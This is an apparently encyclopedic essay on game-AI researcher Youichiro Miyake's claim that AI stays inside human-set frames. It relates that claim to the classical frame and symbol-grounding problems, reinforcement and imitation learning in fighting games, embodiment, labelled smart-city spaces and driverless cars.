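# Youichiro Miyake on the frame problem and the limits of designed and learned intelligence

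## The frame problem, symbol grounding and what Miyake means by a frame

Youichiro Miyake (三宅陽一郎) is a Japanese developer and researcher of artificial intelligence for video games who also writes on the philosophy of AI. He was lead AI architect of Square Enix's role-playing game *Final Fantasy XV* (2016). His doctoral thesis, *デジタルゲームにおける人工知能の動的連携モデルとその実装*, describes the design behind that game, the MCS-AI model, in which one AI directs the whole game, others act as individual characters and another interprets the terrain for the characters. He has also run a lecture series with accompanying books, 人工知能のための哲学塾 ("a philosophy school for AI"). *人工知能の足場として哲学はいかに機能するか* (Miyake, 2022) lists the three parts of the series: one on Western thinkers such as Descartes, Husserl and Merleau-Ponty, one on Eastern thought from Zhuangzi to Zen, and one from 2018 and 2019 on whether people and AI can understand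 or love each other. *人工知能のうしろから世界をのぞいてみる* ("Peeking at the World from Behind AI"; Miyake, 2024), published by Seidosha, collects his essays from journals of philosophy, criticism and AI research. In May 2026 he was a project professor at the University of Tokyo's Institute of Industrial Science.

Miyake holds that almost every AI works inside a "frame" that people have supplied, whereas people can make and change frames for themselves. AI researchers already used the word in "the frame problem", which two logicians in the field described in 1969 and philosophers later broadened. Miyake uses "frame" in a different sense from both the logicians and the philosophers.

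### The 1969 problem

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, from written statements, that a series of actions will reach a goal. Their notation, the situation calculus, represents the world as a sequence of situations, with actions leading from one to another. A fact that can change between situations is called a "fluent". One statement might be that if the robot paints the block red, the block is red in the next situation.

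Now suppose the block was on the table before the robot painted it. Anyone would assume it is still there, but the program cannot infer this, because a statement about colour has no logical consequences for position. The programmer has to add a rule that painting a block does not change its position. McCarthy and Hayes ran into this problem while proving that one person could telephone another. They had to add the assumption that someone who owns a telephone still owns it after looking up a number.

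Suppose a robot has 10 actions in a world of 20 changeable facts. The program may need a statement for each pair of action and fact about whether the action affects the fact, so it may need up to 10 × 20 = 200 statements. If each action changes two facts, 20 of the statements describe changes and the other 180 describe facts staying the same. An eleventh action can add 20 more statements, and with 100 actions and 1,000 facts there can be up to 100,000. The program also has to use these statements at every step, so carrying 18 unchanged facts through a five-step plan takes 90 small deductions just to establish that those facts have not changed.

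McCarthy and Hayes proposed a way to avoid the problem in the same paper. The programmer would attach a group of fluents to a "frame", state only what each action changes, and assume that the rest stays the same. A frame in this sense is a bookkeeping device. Later researchers found ways to make this assumption safe, but it was difficult. Logics that let a program assume a fact persists unless something shows otherwise looked promising at first. In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found that a simple version failed on a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a victim. The logic allowed the expected ending, but it equally allowed one in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives.

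Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 uses one rule per fact:

*A fact holds after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it was already true and the action does not make it false.*

Twenty facts then need 20 rules instead of up to 200 statements. This assumes that the rules list every way each fact can change, which a programmer can guarantee only within the program's own small world.

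In *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, Miracchi (2020) calls this technical question the Narrow Frame Problem and distinguishes it from a generalized one, which is how to design a machine that uses information to behave competently at the kinds of task an intelligent agent can handle. The later logics eased only the narrow problem.

### Dennett's three robots

The best-known illustration of the wider problem comes from the philosopher Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot named R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and works out that pulling the wagon from the room will bring the battery along. R1 gets the battery out in time, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew that, but had not concluded that pulling the wagon out would also bring the bomb.

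So the designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off.

The third robot, R2D1, is designed to label each implication as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, and that it adds each one to a list as soon as it finds it irrelevant. The bomb goes off again before the robot acts.

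Reiter's rules would not have saved R1D1, because its mistake was to consider the walls at all. Its proof about them was correct, and better logic would only have made the proof shorter. R2D1 has a worse problem, because it has to examine an implication to find out that it can ignore it. Both robots lack a way to avoid raising most questions in the first place.

Dennett offers no solution, but he uses the example of a midnight snack to show how much knowledge this requires. To make a turkey sandwich and pour a beer, a person has to know that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar cannot also spread with the knife. People know an enormous number of such facts. They cannot plausibly store them as a list of sentences, and no small set of axioms implies them all. They also have to find the right ones within seconds, since a creature that needed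 a million years to solve a problem would not be intelligent.

Dennett insists that the problem faces everyone who wants to explain thinking, and he credits AI with discovering it. 人工知能学会 (2018), the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, takes the same position in a student handout that retells the robot story and extends the problem to human beings. The philosopher 羽地 argues instead, in *｢フレーム問題｣の解消* ("Dissolving the 'Frame Problem'"), that the problem is a dead end peculiar to the AI research of the time, and that it is a pseudo-problem for human minds because people do not have it. The two sides are closer than they seem, because Dennett asks how people manage to act in time, and 羽地 also wants to know why people do not have the problem, hoping that the answer will help AI research.

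### Symbols that refer only to other symbols

R1D1 had words for walls, wagons and wheels, but what made those words refer to those things is a separate question. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the meanings of a machine's symbols could belong to the machine itself, when they seem to exist only in the heads of the people who read its output. His example is somebody trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters and never to a meaning. A person who already speaks another language might decipher it as a code, but someone with no first language never could, and a program that has only symbols is in the same position.

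*Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, uses a similar example, a detailed encyclopaedia of the world printed in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. The book is nearly useless on its own, despite all the information it contains, but one short text in both Linear A and English would make the whole encyclopaedia readable.

Harnad's own proposal was to ground symbols in the senses. A system would first form copies of what its sensors receive, then learn to pick out the features that mark a category, such as those all horses share. It would attach its elementary symbols to these categories and could then combine them to make new symbols. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and identify the first one they see. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning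 the features, an idea that researchers later took much further with deep learning.

Grounding and relevance are separate problems. A chess program can tell what matters on the board without any contact with real bishops, while a robot with excellent perception could still get stuck sorting relevant facts from irrelevant ones, as R2D1 did. In ordinary life the two problems are connected, because what is relevant usually depends on what things mean. Miracchi gives the example of the rule that a guest invited to dinner by a colleague does not arrive empty-handed. The invitation may come by email or in person, in any wording, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. These cases have little in common except their meaning. Miracchi argues that computation responds only to the formal features that stand for meanings, and blames this for the brittleness of AI systems,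 but is optimistic that people will one day build a machine that copes. A defender of learned systems would argue that formal features can stand in for meanings well enough.

### Miyake's frame

On 20 May 2026 Miyake addressed a study group of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications on the future relationship between people and digital technology. In his slides, *エージェントベースト・ソサエティ* ("Agent-Based Society"), Miyake (2026) briefly defines a frame (フレーム) as a 問題設定, or problem setting. That covers what counts as the situation, which actions are possible and what would count as success, although he does not list these elements himself.

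He makes two claims under the heading of the difference between humans and AI: almost no AI can get outside the frame it has been given, and humans can flexibly create and change frames. On the next slide he adds, without the "almost", that AI never produces problems of its own, can only solve the problems people give it, and cannot solve even similar ones. The last claim differs from the others because it concerns how far a skill carries over, which anybody can test. Refuting it would not refute the claim about who poses the problems, since a system might carry its skills over very widely while people still chose every task it worked on.

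The diagrams that follow show a person among several frames, which contain smaller frames marked as the role of the AI. The frame connects the two, so that the AI becomes an extension of the person. But Miyake writes that this is not cooperation, because cooperation requires parties who remain distinct from each other. He seems to imply that an AI confined to a small part of someone else's problem can be a very good tool but not a partner.

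Miyake's frame problem is very different from the one McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969. In theirs, somebody has already chosen the actions, the facts and the goal, and the remaining task is to write down concisely what stays the same when an action is taken. Even a perfect solution would leave the program as confined, in Miyake's sense, as before.

Miyake's frame problem is closer to Dennett's, and the difference is easier to miss. Dennett's robots also have their task from the start, to rescue the battery, but they fail because nothing limits what they consider while doing it. Miyake's complaint is that the machine has a boundary it cannot move. A program that plays Go shows the difference. The rules fix exactly what each move changes, so the 1969 problem hardly arises, and everything relevant to the game is on the board, so Dennett's problem does not arise either. Yet the program is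 a clear case of an AI inside a frame, since it will never lose interest in the game or decide that the board should be bigger.

The two ideas connect through the designer. One practical way to keep a robot from failing as R2D1 did is for a person to decide beforehand what it will need to consider, and that decision is a large part of what Miyake means by a problem setting. The two senses are even closer in the Japanese wording. In its handout, 人工知能学会 defines the frame problem as the difficulty of properly setting the frame (枠) for thinking when countless events are possible. On that definition, Miyake's AI never faces the frame problem, because a person has already set the frame. But Miyake also claims that people make frames flexibly. That claim needs an explanation of how they do it, which was Dennett's question, and the slides contain none.

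### The claim from 2019 to 2026

Miyake's 2019 slides on how to explain AI to secondary-school pupils, *人工知能を開発する側から見る人間の条件* ("The Human Condition Seen from the Side that Develops AI"), already have the same diagram of a person, their frames and the AI's small ones, with the same remark that this is not cooperation. They also have the same chart dividing problems into those whose frame is closed and those whose frame is not, a distinction he ties to closed and open problems. The wording on these slides was the same in May 2026.

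The 2019 slides also suggest what a small frame looks like in practice. Miyake lists the events of a working day: checking mail, meetings, writing a technical design, persuading colleagues, an argument, coffee alone in the canteen, someone arriving with a personal problem. He writes that AI will take over some of this, so developers should build AI on the assumption that it will be paired with a person. On his account, the AI handles parts of the day while the person keeps track of its overall purpose.

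Neither フレーム問題 (the frame problem) nor シンボルグラウンディング (symbol grounding) appears in the text of the January 2022 or May 2026 slides. This is weak evidence about Miyake's views, since slides abbreviate an argument and he may have said more aloud, but it leaves readers to make the link between his "frame" and the classical problem. The 2022 lecture comes closest to both problems. It contrasts a Western way of making AI, which stacks up elements, with an Eastern one, which digs an intelligence out of a sea of chaos. Dennett's designers worked in the Western way, adding knowledge and then needing a way to keep most of it out of the robot's deliberations. In the same slides, Miyake equates knowledge representation, the form in which a program holds facts about its world, with concepts from biology and psychology for how surroundings appear to an animal as things to act on. This is close to Harnad's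 demand that symbols connect to something besides other symbols.

Miyake's treatment of IBM's question-answering system Watson is even closer to Harnad's symbol grounding problem. His slide shows Watson linking the word "apple" to "red" at 90 per cent, "sweet" at 70 and "Aomori", the apple-growing prefecture, at 55. He comments that Watson holds only statistical information about symbols.

Watson is one of five examples given for the statement that AI is specialised intelligence and can do only one thing. The others are AlphaGo, a navigation system, a cleaning robot and a cooking robot. Miyake (2026) repeats the statement with the same five examples in *ゲームと人工知能* ("Games and AI"), a sample curriculum from July 2026. None of the five examples is a language model, although his slides for the ministry two months earlier name GPT and Gemini as examples of reasoning in language.

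## Designed symbols and deep learning compared

Miyake and Manabe (2018), in *Game AI techniques from algorithmic approach to machine learning*, a course for developers, start with a small map containing a rock, a pond, a player and an enemy. The simplest enemy follows a script. It wanders around area B while the player is in area A, and attacks when the player enters B. Miyake and Manabe object that this is the designer's idea, not the character's. Their better enemy has terrain data and a method for working out which points the player can see, and it uses these to choose whether to attack, hide or threaten. They summarize this as "Intelligence = Knowledge × Thinking", and the designer supplies both the knowledge and the thinking.

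Learning changes the second factor. Miyake's July 2026 slides show the same agent architecture twice, as a chain from the senses through knowledge, decision and movement back to the world. The second drawing replaces the function that makes the decision with a neural network. The rest of the chain is unchanged, so one module still turns sensory input into a description of the situation, and another still turns the chosen action into motion.

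### Learning the decision

Miyake explains the function with a fighting game. The state, *s*, describes the moment in terms such as coordinates, speed and posture. The action, *a*, is a kick, a punch or a fireball. The reward, *r*, is a number that measures success. *Q(s, a)* is the reward the character can expect from taking action *a* in state *s*, so the character decides by picking the action with the highest Q.

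Q-learning, a method from 1989, finds these values by trial and error. After each action the program corrects its old estimate:

*Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]*

Here *s′* is the state the action led to, and *max Q(s′, a′)* is the highest value among the actions *a′* available there. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the error in the old estimate.

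Suppose the program values a close-range kick at 2. The kick lands and earns a reward of 5, and the best action in the next state has a value of 4. With γ at 0.9, the kick now looks worth 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6, so the old estimate was 6.6 too low. With α at 0.1, the program adds a tenth of that difference, raising the value to 2.66.

A table can hold these values if there are only a few states. Continuous positions and speeds create far too many states for a table, so a deep Q-network (DQN) calculates the values instead, and training adjusts its connections to reduce the same error. The network can also estimate values for states that weren't in its training.

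The program learns only the values. People decide what *s* contains, which actions exist and what earns a reward, and the choice of reward can reverse the program's behaviour. Miyake's slides include Microsoft's experiments with the fighting game *Tao Feng* (2003). One version rewarded the program when a particular fighter lost health, and another punished it when either fighter did. Under the second rule, the same algorithm scores best when neither fighter gets hurt, which favours avoiding the fight.

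DeepMind's 2013 Atari player needed less from its designers. They did not choose coordinates or postures for it, because the network formed its own features from the screen image, with the game's score as the reward. Miyake notes on his slide that the controls were taught in advance (操作はあらかじめ教える), so the network started with a known set of controls and had to learn what each was good for.

He also lists the four Atari games in which the later versions had trouble scoring for the longest time: *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall*, *Solaris* and *Skiing*. In *Montezuma's Revenge* a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, so a beginner's reward is nearly always zero and the formula has almost nothing to learn from. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all four games in 2020, partly because its designers had changed the definition of success by adding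 a second reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which made it explore much better.

Miyake's teaching gives a newer example of the same craft. At CEDEC 2026, a Japanese conference for game developers, he shared a session with Kuwahara, a graduate student at Rikkyo University who had trained a dragon to fly in three dimensions. According to Kasai (葛西, 2026), in *なぜゲームAI開発の知見は受け継がれにくいのか？*, flying straight and rolling would normally need separate reward functions. Kuwahara used one function with an adjustable target for the G-force on the dragon. The dragon learns how to fly well by the standard Kuwahara sets. The force is 1 G in level flight and higher in a sharp turn, so changing the target makes the dragon fly calmly or dramatically.

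### A network that copies a player

The July slides also contain a network for *Samurai Shodown*, a one-on-one fighting game. Hisanobu Tomari, who worked at the game's publisher SNK, developed the network and described it in *ニューラルネットワークを用いたAIの格闘ゲームへの組み込み* (泊, 2019). He wanted the game to learn how a particular person fights, so that other people could download the model and play against it. The network had to train on the console during play, so Tomari kept it as small as possible and designed it to learn from short sessions. He contrasts it with OpenAI Five, which learned *Dota 2* on 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics chips.

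This is imitation, so the network needs no reward. Whatever the player pressed at a given moment is the right answer for that moment.

The network takes in 76 items describing the state of the game. They pass through an ordinary layer and a "clockwork" recurrent network, whose parts update at different speeds so that it can retain both recent and older events. One output gives probabilities for 9 settings of the direction keys (eight directions and neutral). The other does the same for 16 settings of the buttons, which is how many four buttons allow if each is either up or down. That makes 9 × 16 = 144 combinations at any moment, 20,736 for two moments in a row and almost three million for three.

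A player may tend to back away after a blocked attack, but only when low on health, and may never have noticed the habit. Nobody has to name the habit or write a rule for it, because training finds which patterns in the 76 values go with which keys. The recurrent part can also work out things that are not among those values, such as how long the opponent has been hesitating.

The network cannot add to its 76 inputs, though. If they leave out what the players are saying to each other on the sofa, more training will not add it. The network also cannot add to its 16 button settings, so it will never pause the match or propose a different game. Its aim is fixed too. Because it is trained to imitate a player, it has no way to detect that the player should have fought better.

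These limits are a literal form of Miyake's "frame", but the two fighting games show that a frame can be tighter or looser. In his Q-learning example, a designer has already packaged the fireball as a single action. The *Samurai Shodown* network gets raw key settings and has to assemble special moves from them, so its designers left a great deal to learning, but not everything.

A looser frame can produce surprises. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, which Miyake also covers, agents could move boxes, ramps and long boards and lock them in place. They discovered six strategies one after another, using the same few actions and pursuing the same reward throughout. In the fifth, the seekers climbed onto a box and rode it over the hiders' walls, which the researchers had not expected to be possible.

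### Where Miyake draws the line

In *汎用性の創発を脳に学ぶために*, Hiroshi Yamakawa (山川, 2016) distinguishes two ways to represent knowledge. In a symbolic representation, a particular value has a particular meaning, as in "door: open", and people can read it, discuss it and program with it. A distributed representation spreads a concept over many numbers, none of which means anything alone. People can hardly read or program with these numbers, but a machine can use them to measure how close two concepts are. The *Samurai Shodown* network has both kinds of representation. People named its 76 inputs and its key settings, and the network learned the patterns in between.

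Miyake himself contrasts what machines and people do well. Four slides on how people have developed AI, from his May 2026 presentation to the communications ministry, show a chart labelled "machine" and "human", with entries such as symbols, pictures, video, categories, concepts and meaning. The second slide adds deep learning to the chart. On the third, he writes that machines' strengths, which are processing information, pictures and video, are the exact opposite of people's, which are concepts, images and imagination. The fourth adds the labels "information processing" and "AI". The slides contain little beyond these labels, but they probably mean that ordinary computing starts from the machine's side, AI tries to reach the human side, and deep learning has taken AI further by getting from raw pictures to categories and meanings.

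"Exact opposite" is hard to defend in 2026, when machines produce pictures, stories and films on request. Miyake's July slides include a rough guide to how AI and people divide the work, in which AI's share appears to be 90 per cent for two-dimensional images, 80 for voice, 70 for language, 50 for 3D models, 45 for music and 30 for animation. If imagination were AI's weak point, its share should not be highest for images.

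Those figures fit another of his May slides much better. It puts language reasoning beside spatial reasoning, with "GPT, Gemini etc." under the first and only a question mark under the second. He defines spatial reasoning as recognising a space by imagining one's body in it and using that to guide action, as animals do. A cat does something like this when it looks at a gap in a fence. The slide separates language from space, with learned systems already established in language. He also credits GPT and Gemini with "reasoning" (推論), which is much more than he grants IBM's Watson, whose knowledge he describes as mere statistics about symbols.

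### The case for learned features

Others go further and argue that learning removes the frame and grounding problems altogether. In *AIの未解決問題とDeep Learning*, Yutaka Matsuo (松尾, 2014) argues that nearly all of AI's old difficulties are about how a machine can get a good representation from data. His main example is the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a small number of units and is trained to reconstruct the original from them. If the reconstruction is accurate, those units must have captured what matters in the data. A second autoencoder can then compress their values, and repeating this produces increasingly abstract layers.

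For Matsuo, the frame problem concerns what a machine should represent about its surroundings. If programmers decide this beforehand, they leave gaps, and eventually something happens that the representation does not cover. A machine that learns what to represent from records of many situations should seldom meet such an event. He similarly argues that the grounding problem arises because people give the machine ready-made symbols. If the machine first finds a category in the data and only then attaches a name to it, the name is connected to the thing from the start. This is close to Harnad's own proposal to ground symbols in learned categories.

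Q-learning supports Matsuo's position on the frame problem better than the autoencoder does. Dennett's robots fail because they deliberate about irrelevant details such as wall colours and wheel turns. A trained DQN never does this, because training has already given wall colour almost no influence on its choices. If wall colour began to matter, the network would need more training.

The autoencoder is a weaker answer because it learns to restore its input, and what matters in a picture may cover few pixels, as a bomb on a wagon does. "Seldom" also describes the average case, and Dennett's robot needed to cope with one unusual room.

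Matsuo listed time, action and thinking as still missing, and he returned to them in 2016 in *Deep Learningから身体性、シンボルグラウンディングへ*. That paper begins with SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program of 1968 to 1970, which could obey an order to put a green cone on a red block and answer questions about what supported what. It worked because Winograd had designed every detail of its world of blocks. Matsuo proposes letting a generative model, a network that produces pictures or predictions, learn such a world from data. One network, trained on the movement of billiard balls, could predict the effect of a push in a given direction. Another predicted the next Atari picture after each possible action, which raised a DQN's scores.

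Matsuo puts language on top of this simulator. He suggests that understanding a sentence means being able to turn it into an experience, which he defines as a stream of signals from sensors and muscles or motors, and to turn an experience back into a sentence. Networks of the time could already caption photographs and draw a stop sign flying through the sky, and ten years later both are routine. He was less sure about abstract ideas, tastes such as beauty or deliciousness, and whether a machine needs a body like ours to form concepts we would recognise.

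Miyake's question mark and Matsuo's simulator have a lot in common. One of Miyake's May slides proposes a city AI that combines a digital copy of the city with a deep-learning "world model" and makes decisions by simulating their consequences. So he seems to expect learning to supply much of the missing spatial reasoning. Matsuo's argument doesn't refute Miyake's claim about frames, however, because a simulator can predict where a pushed billiard ball will go, but someone still has to set the goal of getting it into the pocket.

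### Language without grounding

Matsuo wants to ground words in experience through machine learning, whereas the linguist Koji Kawahara (川原, 2025) argues in *言語学からみた記号接地，問題？* that language models do not need grounding. They have no direct sensory contact with the world, yet they use language very well and can handle new terms. Kawahara's explanation, which draws on a 2024 paper by Harnad, is that such a large amount of training text contains enough regularities of usage, frequency and context to substitute for grounding.

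He makes a similar case about people, noting that blind speakers use colour words competently and that people who have never been in a relationship can talk about love. He also cites brain scans of children in which numerals and quantities produce similar patterns at age five but less similar ones by eight, so the symbol seems to become less tied to the world as the child learns.

Kawahara bases this view on generative grammar, his field, which treats a language as a system that grows inside each speaker's brain from an inborn capacity. He argues that if no symbol system exists outside people, there is nothing to ground, and researchers should instead ask how symbol systems emerge.

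His evidence about performance is strong. A machine can discuss a red apple without having seen one, and anyone who predicted that ungrounded symbols would never yield fluent, useful language was wrong. But Harnad asked whether the meanings belong to the machine or only to its readers, and good performance does not settle that. The human examples are also weaker than they look, because Harnad required direct experience only behind enough elementary words to build the others from, and a blind speaker has touched, heard and tasted many things. Current versions of GPT and Gemini also take in pictures and sound, so they are no longer pure cases of language without senses.

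Kawahara also concedes that language models cannot understand or feel the physical world as Helen Keller could through the senses she had, and that they do not explain human language, which children acquire from a small amount of messy data.

Miyake's May and July 2026 slides mention neither Matsuo nor Kawahara, so any reply to them has to come from what he says on other subjects. The question mark under spatial reasoning would serve as a partial reply to Kawahara, since Miyake accepts that the models reason in language but denies that this gives them a grasp of space. Kawahara's first concession is nearly the same.

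### Combining the two

In practice, Miyake uses designed symbols and learning together. Jitao Zhou and Miyake (周 and 三宅, 2022) combined them in a single fighting character in *アクションゲームにおけるディープニューラルネットワーク付きステートマシンを用いたキャラクターAI強化学習*. A state machine divides the character's behaviour into named states, with rules for moving between them, and each state has its own deep network. The active state's network controls the character and learns from what happens. When the character changes state, that network stops learning until the character returns to its state.

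If the states were "approach" and "attack", for example, a designer could see at a glance which one the character was in, and could retrain a clumsy attack without spoiling a good approach. A designer could do neither with the alternative they tested against, a single network for the whole fight. The drawback of using states is that the character can only be in one that somebody has named.

His plan for language models follows the same pattern. In the MCS-AI model of May 2026, language AI belongs to the character AI, generative AI to the meta-AI that runs the whole game, and "spatial computing" to the spatial AI. Each adds to an existing role, and no single model fills all three.

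Speed is one reason to keep the roles apart. According to Miyake's July slides, an action game makes decisions in close to a sixtieth of a second. The slides also describe *Earth: Revival*, a Chinese game that used GPT-3 to produce its characters' conversation in under 800 milliseconds. Players can comfortably wait that long for a reply in a chat, but at 60 frames per second the same delay would take up to 48 frames of a sword fight.

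Miyake suggests that people make 100 per cent of a game and AI add another 20 per cent of variation, such as an extra dungeon floor, a side branch in the story or slightly different music for each player. He does not expect most of it to be good, but he thinks perhaps one in a thousand versions will be a masterpiece, so players would upload theirs to a server with a ranking.

Kasai's report lists the use of hybrid AI as a subject of the CEDEC 2026 session. In the same session, Kuwahara compared two ways to balance a pen upright on a moving platform. A conventional controller, which engineers derive from equations, scored better than reinforcement learning. Kuwahara preferred the learned controller for games because it wobbled and recovered much as a person would.

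## Whether AI can act in a world nobody has bounded

Unlike streets and offices, Go and the fighting games are worlds that people finished building before an AI acted in them. In the part of his May 2026 slides about what AI does well and badly, Miyake distinguishes closed problems from open ones, and specialised situations from general ones. A closed problem has no chance events (偶発性), and his examples are diagnosis from medical images, shogi and Go. A specialised situation has been completely defined by somebody, as in precision assembly or route search. He writes that AI already beats people at both, but that it basically cannot handle (基本的に対応できない) open problems or general situations.

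His chart of closed and open frames combines the two distinctions. It groups image diagnosis, shogi, Go and document formatting together, and puts movement, driving, embodiment and new kinds of art in another group. Miyake also marks the problems that AI will eventually cover and those that people are good at, and adds the words "complete singularity". He seems to expect that AI will one day handle the problems people are good at, so "cannot" describes only current AI.

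A world is open when nobody could have listed its possibilities beforehand, so chance events are a poor test of openness. Backgammon players roll dice on every turn, yet a program was playing close to the level of the best humans in the early 1990s, because the rules list every possible roll. A program that reads medical scans, however, may encounter an implant that was absent from its training data.

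Another of his slides compares an online game with physical space. The game has a prepared story, and its characters have their roles from the start. Physical space has "infinite elements" (無限の要素), including the economy, personal relationships and society, and a person's role in it is "unknown". A shopkeeper in a game sells potions, but a real one may also have to help a customer who has fainted, which isn't part of the job description.

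Miyake writes that AI agents have existed since the 1990s and began to develop rapidly in 2025, while autonomous AI does not exist yet but will advance dramatically in the 2030s. Both sense, judge and act for themselves, but an agent has a single function, while autonomous AI, which he also calls general-purpose AI, is not limited to one.

By that definition, his forecast seems to have set the date too late, since one model can now debug a program, search the web and plan a journey. But another slide sets a higher standard, which requires an autonomous system to be aware of itself in the world and to design its own learning to suit its environment. Today's models don't clearly meet that standard, and developers still decide most of what these models learn from.

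### A body that selects what matters

Miyake describes two ways for AI to enter the open world. The older one comes from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used the word Umwelt for the world as one kind of animal perceives and acts on it. *Embodiment of an Agent as the Umwelt* (Nakashima, 2012) retells Uexküll's best-known example, the tick. After mating, the eyeless female climbs a tree, guided by her light-sensitive skin, and waits. When she smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, she lets go. If she lands on something warm, she feels her way to a spot with little hair and burrows in. If it is cold, she has missed and has to start again.

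Unlike Dennett's robot R2D1, the tick has almost nothing to ignore. She cannot perceive the colour of the leaves, for example, so she never has to dismiss it as irrelevant.

Miyake (2019), in *デジハリ講義 第7回「人工知能と哲学」*, a lecture on AI and philosophy, quotes Uexküll's view that an animal shapes its environment according to its own needs, and that the nervous system of higher animals also builds an inner counterpart of the world, so that an animal flees from the image of its enemy that it has constructed there. Miyake builds this into his agent architecture, in which information about an object rises through several increasingly abstract layers, and he labels the lowest one "Umwelt". In a February 2017 talk, reported in Synced's *Awareness and Consciousness of Game Character in Digital Game World*, he similarly defined intelligence in games as a feedback loop between a character's body and its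 environment.

In a game, however, the designer decides what the character can perceive. Nakashima raises the same difficulty about robots. He thinks engineers could build a mechanical tick using Rodney Brooks's approach, which connects sensors to actions without an internal model of the world. But the tick would only imitate the result and would lack what he calls the "design", the choice of what to notice and act on. He believes only an evolutionary process can supply that.

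So a body does not remove the relevance problem. Natural selection sorted relevant signals from irrelevant ones for the tick by eliminating a very large number of ticks that waited for the wrong thing. Nakashima also borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry, a mousetrap that works without measuring the mouse because its maker relied on mice being a certain size. If the mouse is very small, the bar misses. A body contains similar assumptions, which hold only while the world stays as it was when the body took shape.

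Nakashima argues that people have not solved the general frame problem either, and get by because they limit their reasoning to what daily life requires. This shows in artificial puzzles far from daily life, such as Dennett's room with the bomb, which some people would probably fail too.

Others think a body is not enough unless something matters to the system that has it. Morioka (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Contemporary Philosophy*, reviews several versions of this view. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that Brooks's robots react only to fixed features of their surroundings, and thought a program would need a model of a body very like ours, with its needs, pains and cultural background. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke start from metabolism. A cell dies if it stops exchanging matter with its surroundings, whereas a robot can be switched off and on again and carry on as before.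 Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, whatever an observer thinks. Froese and Ziemke say such a system creates its own "problems to be solved", which Miyake says AI never does.

Morioka presumes that an organism like slime mould may have solved the frame problem. When researchers spread a starving slime mould through a small maze with food in two places, it withdrew from the dead ends and thickened along the shortest route between the food. Morioka's claim is generous, since the experiment shows the slime mould dealing with only one sort of difficulty. Having problems of one's own is also separate from being able to cope with unfamiliar ones, since slime mould has hunger but a very narrow range of skills, while a language model has an enormous range of skills without hunger.

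In *Mindfulness and AI* (2019), Miyake writes that Buddhism tries to free people from worldly desires (煩悩), whereas AI developers want to give their systems some, and he asks how they could. Kodansha's *The Potential of Eastern AI* (2023), an introduction to an interview with him, describes his preference for an "Eastern" AI that starts from the body and its relationships and puts existence before function. He told an interviewer that year that he would rather start by giving an AI a foundation as an existence, even if it had no use at first. Nobody would have defined success for such an AI, so it would escape at least one part of a frame in his sense, but its makers would find it very hard to tell whether it was working.

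### A world with labels

The other way is to change the world so that machines can read it, as game developers already do. In slides for a lecture at the University of Tokyo in November 2023, Miyake shows terrain with labels for the characters to use. A patch of earth has a movement cost of 0.5 and a visibility of 1.0, while a patch of swamp has 0.8 and 0.7. The label on an object records its weight and hardness, which way it can move, and whether a character can lift it or stand on it. A lever's label records both the action, pulling the lever, and its effect, opening the door.

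Later in the lecture, the same kind of label appears in a building. Areas of floor have recommended altitudes of 5, 7 or 10 metres, presumably for drones. A glass wall has an instruction never to hit it. The lift entrance has an instruction to send "message 001" to use the lift, so a robot can use it without knowing how lifts work.

Miyake calls the shared version of this information "common ground". In his May slides, a spatial AI combines what people already know about a place, such as a building's blueprints, with scans and observation. Robots and other agents all use the result. He also puts AI into doors, door handles and rooms, which direct the agents that use them. Miyake's *From Digital Game AI to Smart City*, in the UTokyo-IIS Bulletin, treats a room or other area controlled by a spatial AI as the smallest unit of a smart city. A city would connect many of these units until they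 covered it. Miyake Lab's *Linking Smart City and Metaverse by Spatial AI* (2024) describes the aim as making the entire urban space intelligent.

The 2023 lecture includes one test of the wider plan, a 2021 simulation by 石政龍矢 and Miyake that compared a city with and without a meta-AI in charge. People in the city as a whole were better off with the meta-AI in every pattern tried. According to the slide, the size of the difference means little because the aim was only to confirm that the meta-AI worked. The simulation is also weak evidence about open problems, since the programmers had defined the city themselves.

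The approach should work well in places with one owner and slow change, such as a warehouse or a hospital, but a street is harder. A surface can still be labelled as safe floor after somebody has spilled oil on it, and continual scanning helps only if the system can recognise oil and infer its consequences. Common ground enlarges the region in which the frame is closed. That may be enough for many robots, but it leaves open what a machine should do when the labels are wrong.

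### Driving

Miyake lists driving among the problems outside AI's reach, but it was already a bad example when he presented it. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026). The analysis is Waymo's own, and the company chooses where its cars go. Even so, city streets are full of cyclists, double-parked vans and children, and the cars aren't told in advance what any of them will do.

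Fortune also reports that on 11 November California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most human drivers would understand at once why a row of patrol cars was blocking the road. Common ground might have prevented this if the road crew had published the closure in a form the cars could read, but crews would have to do so for every closure.

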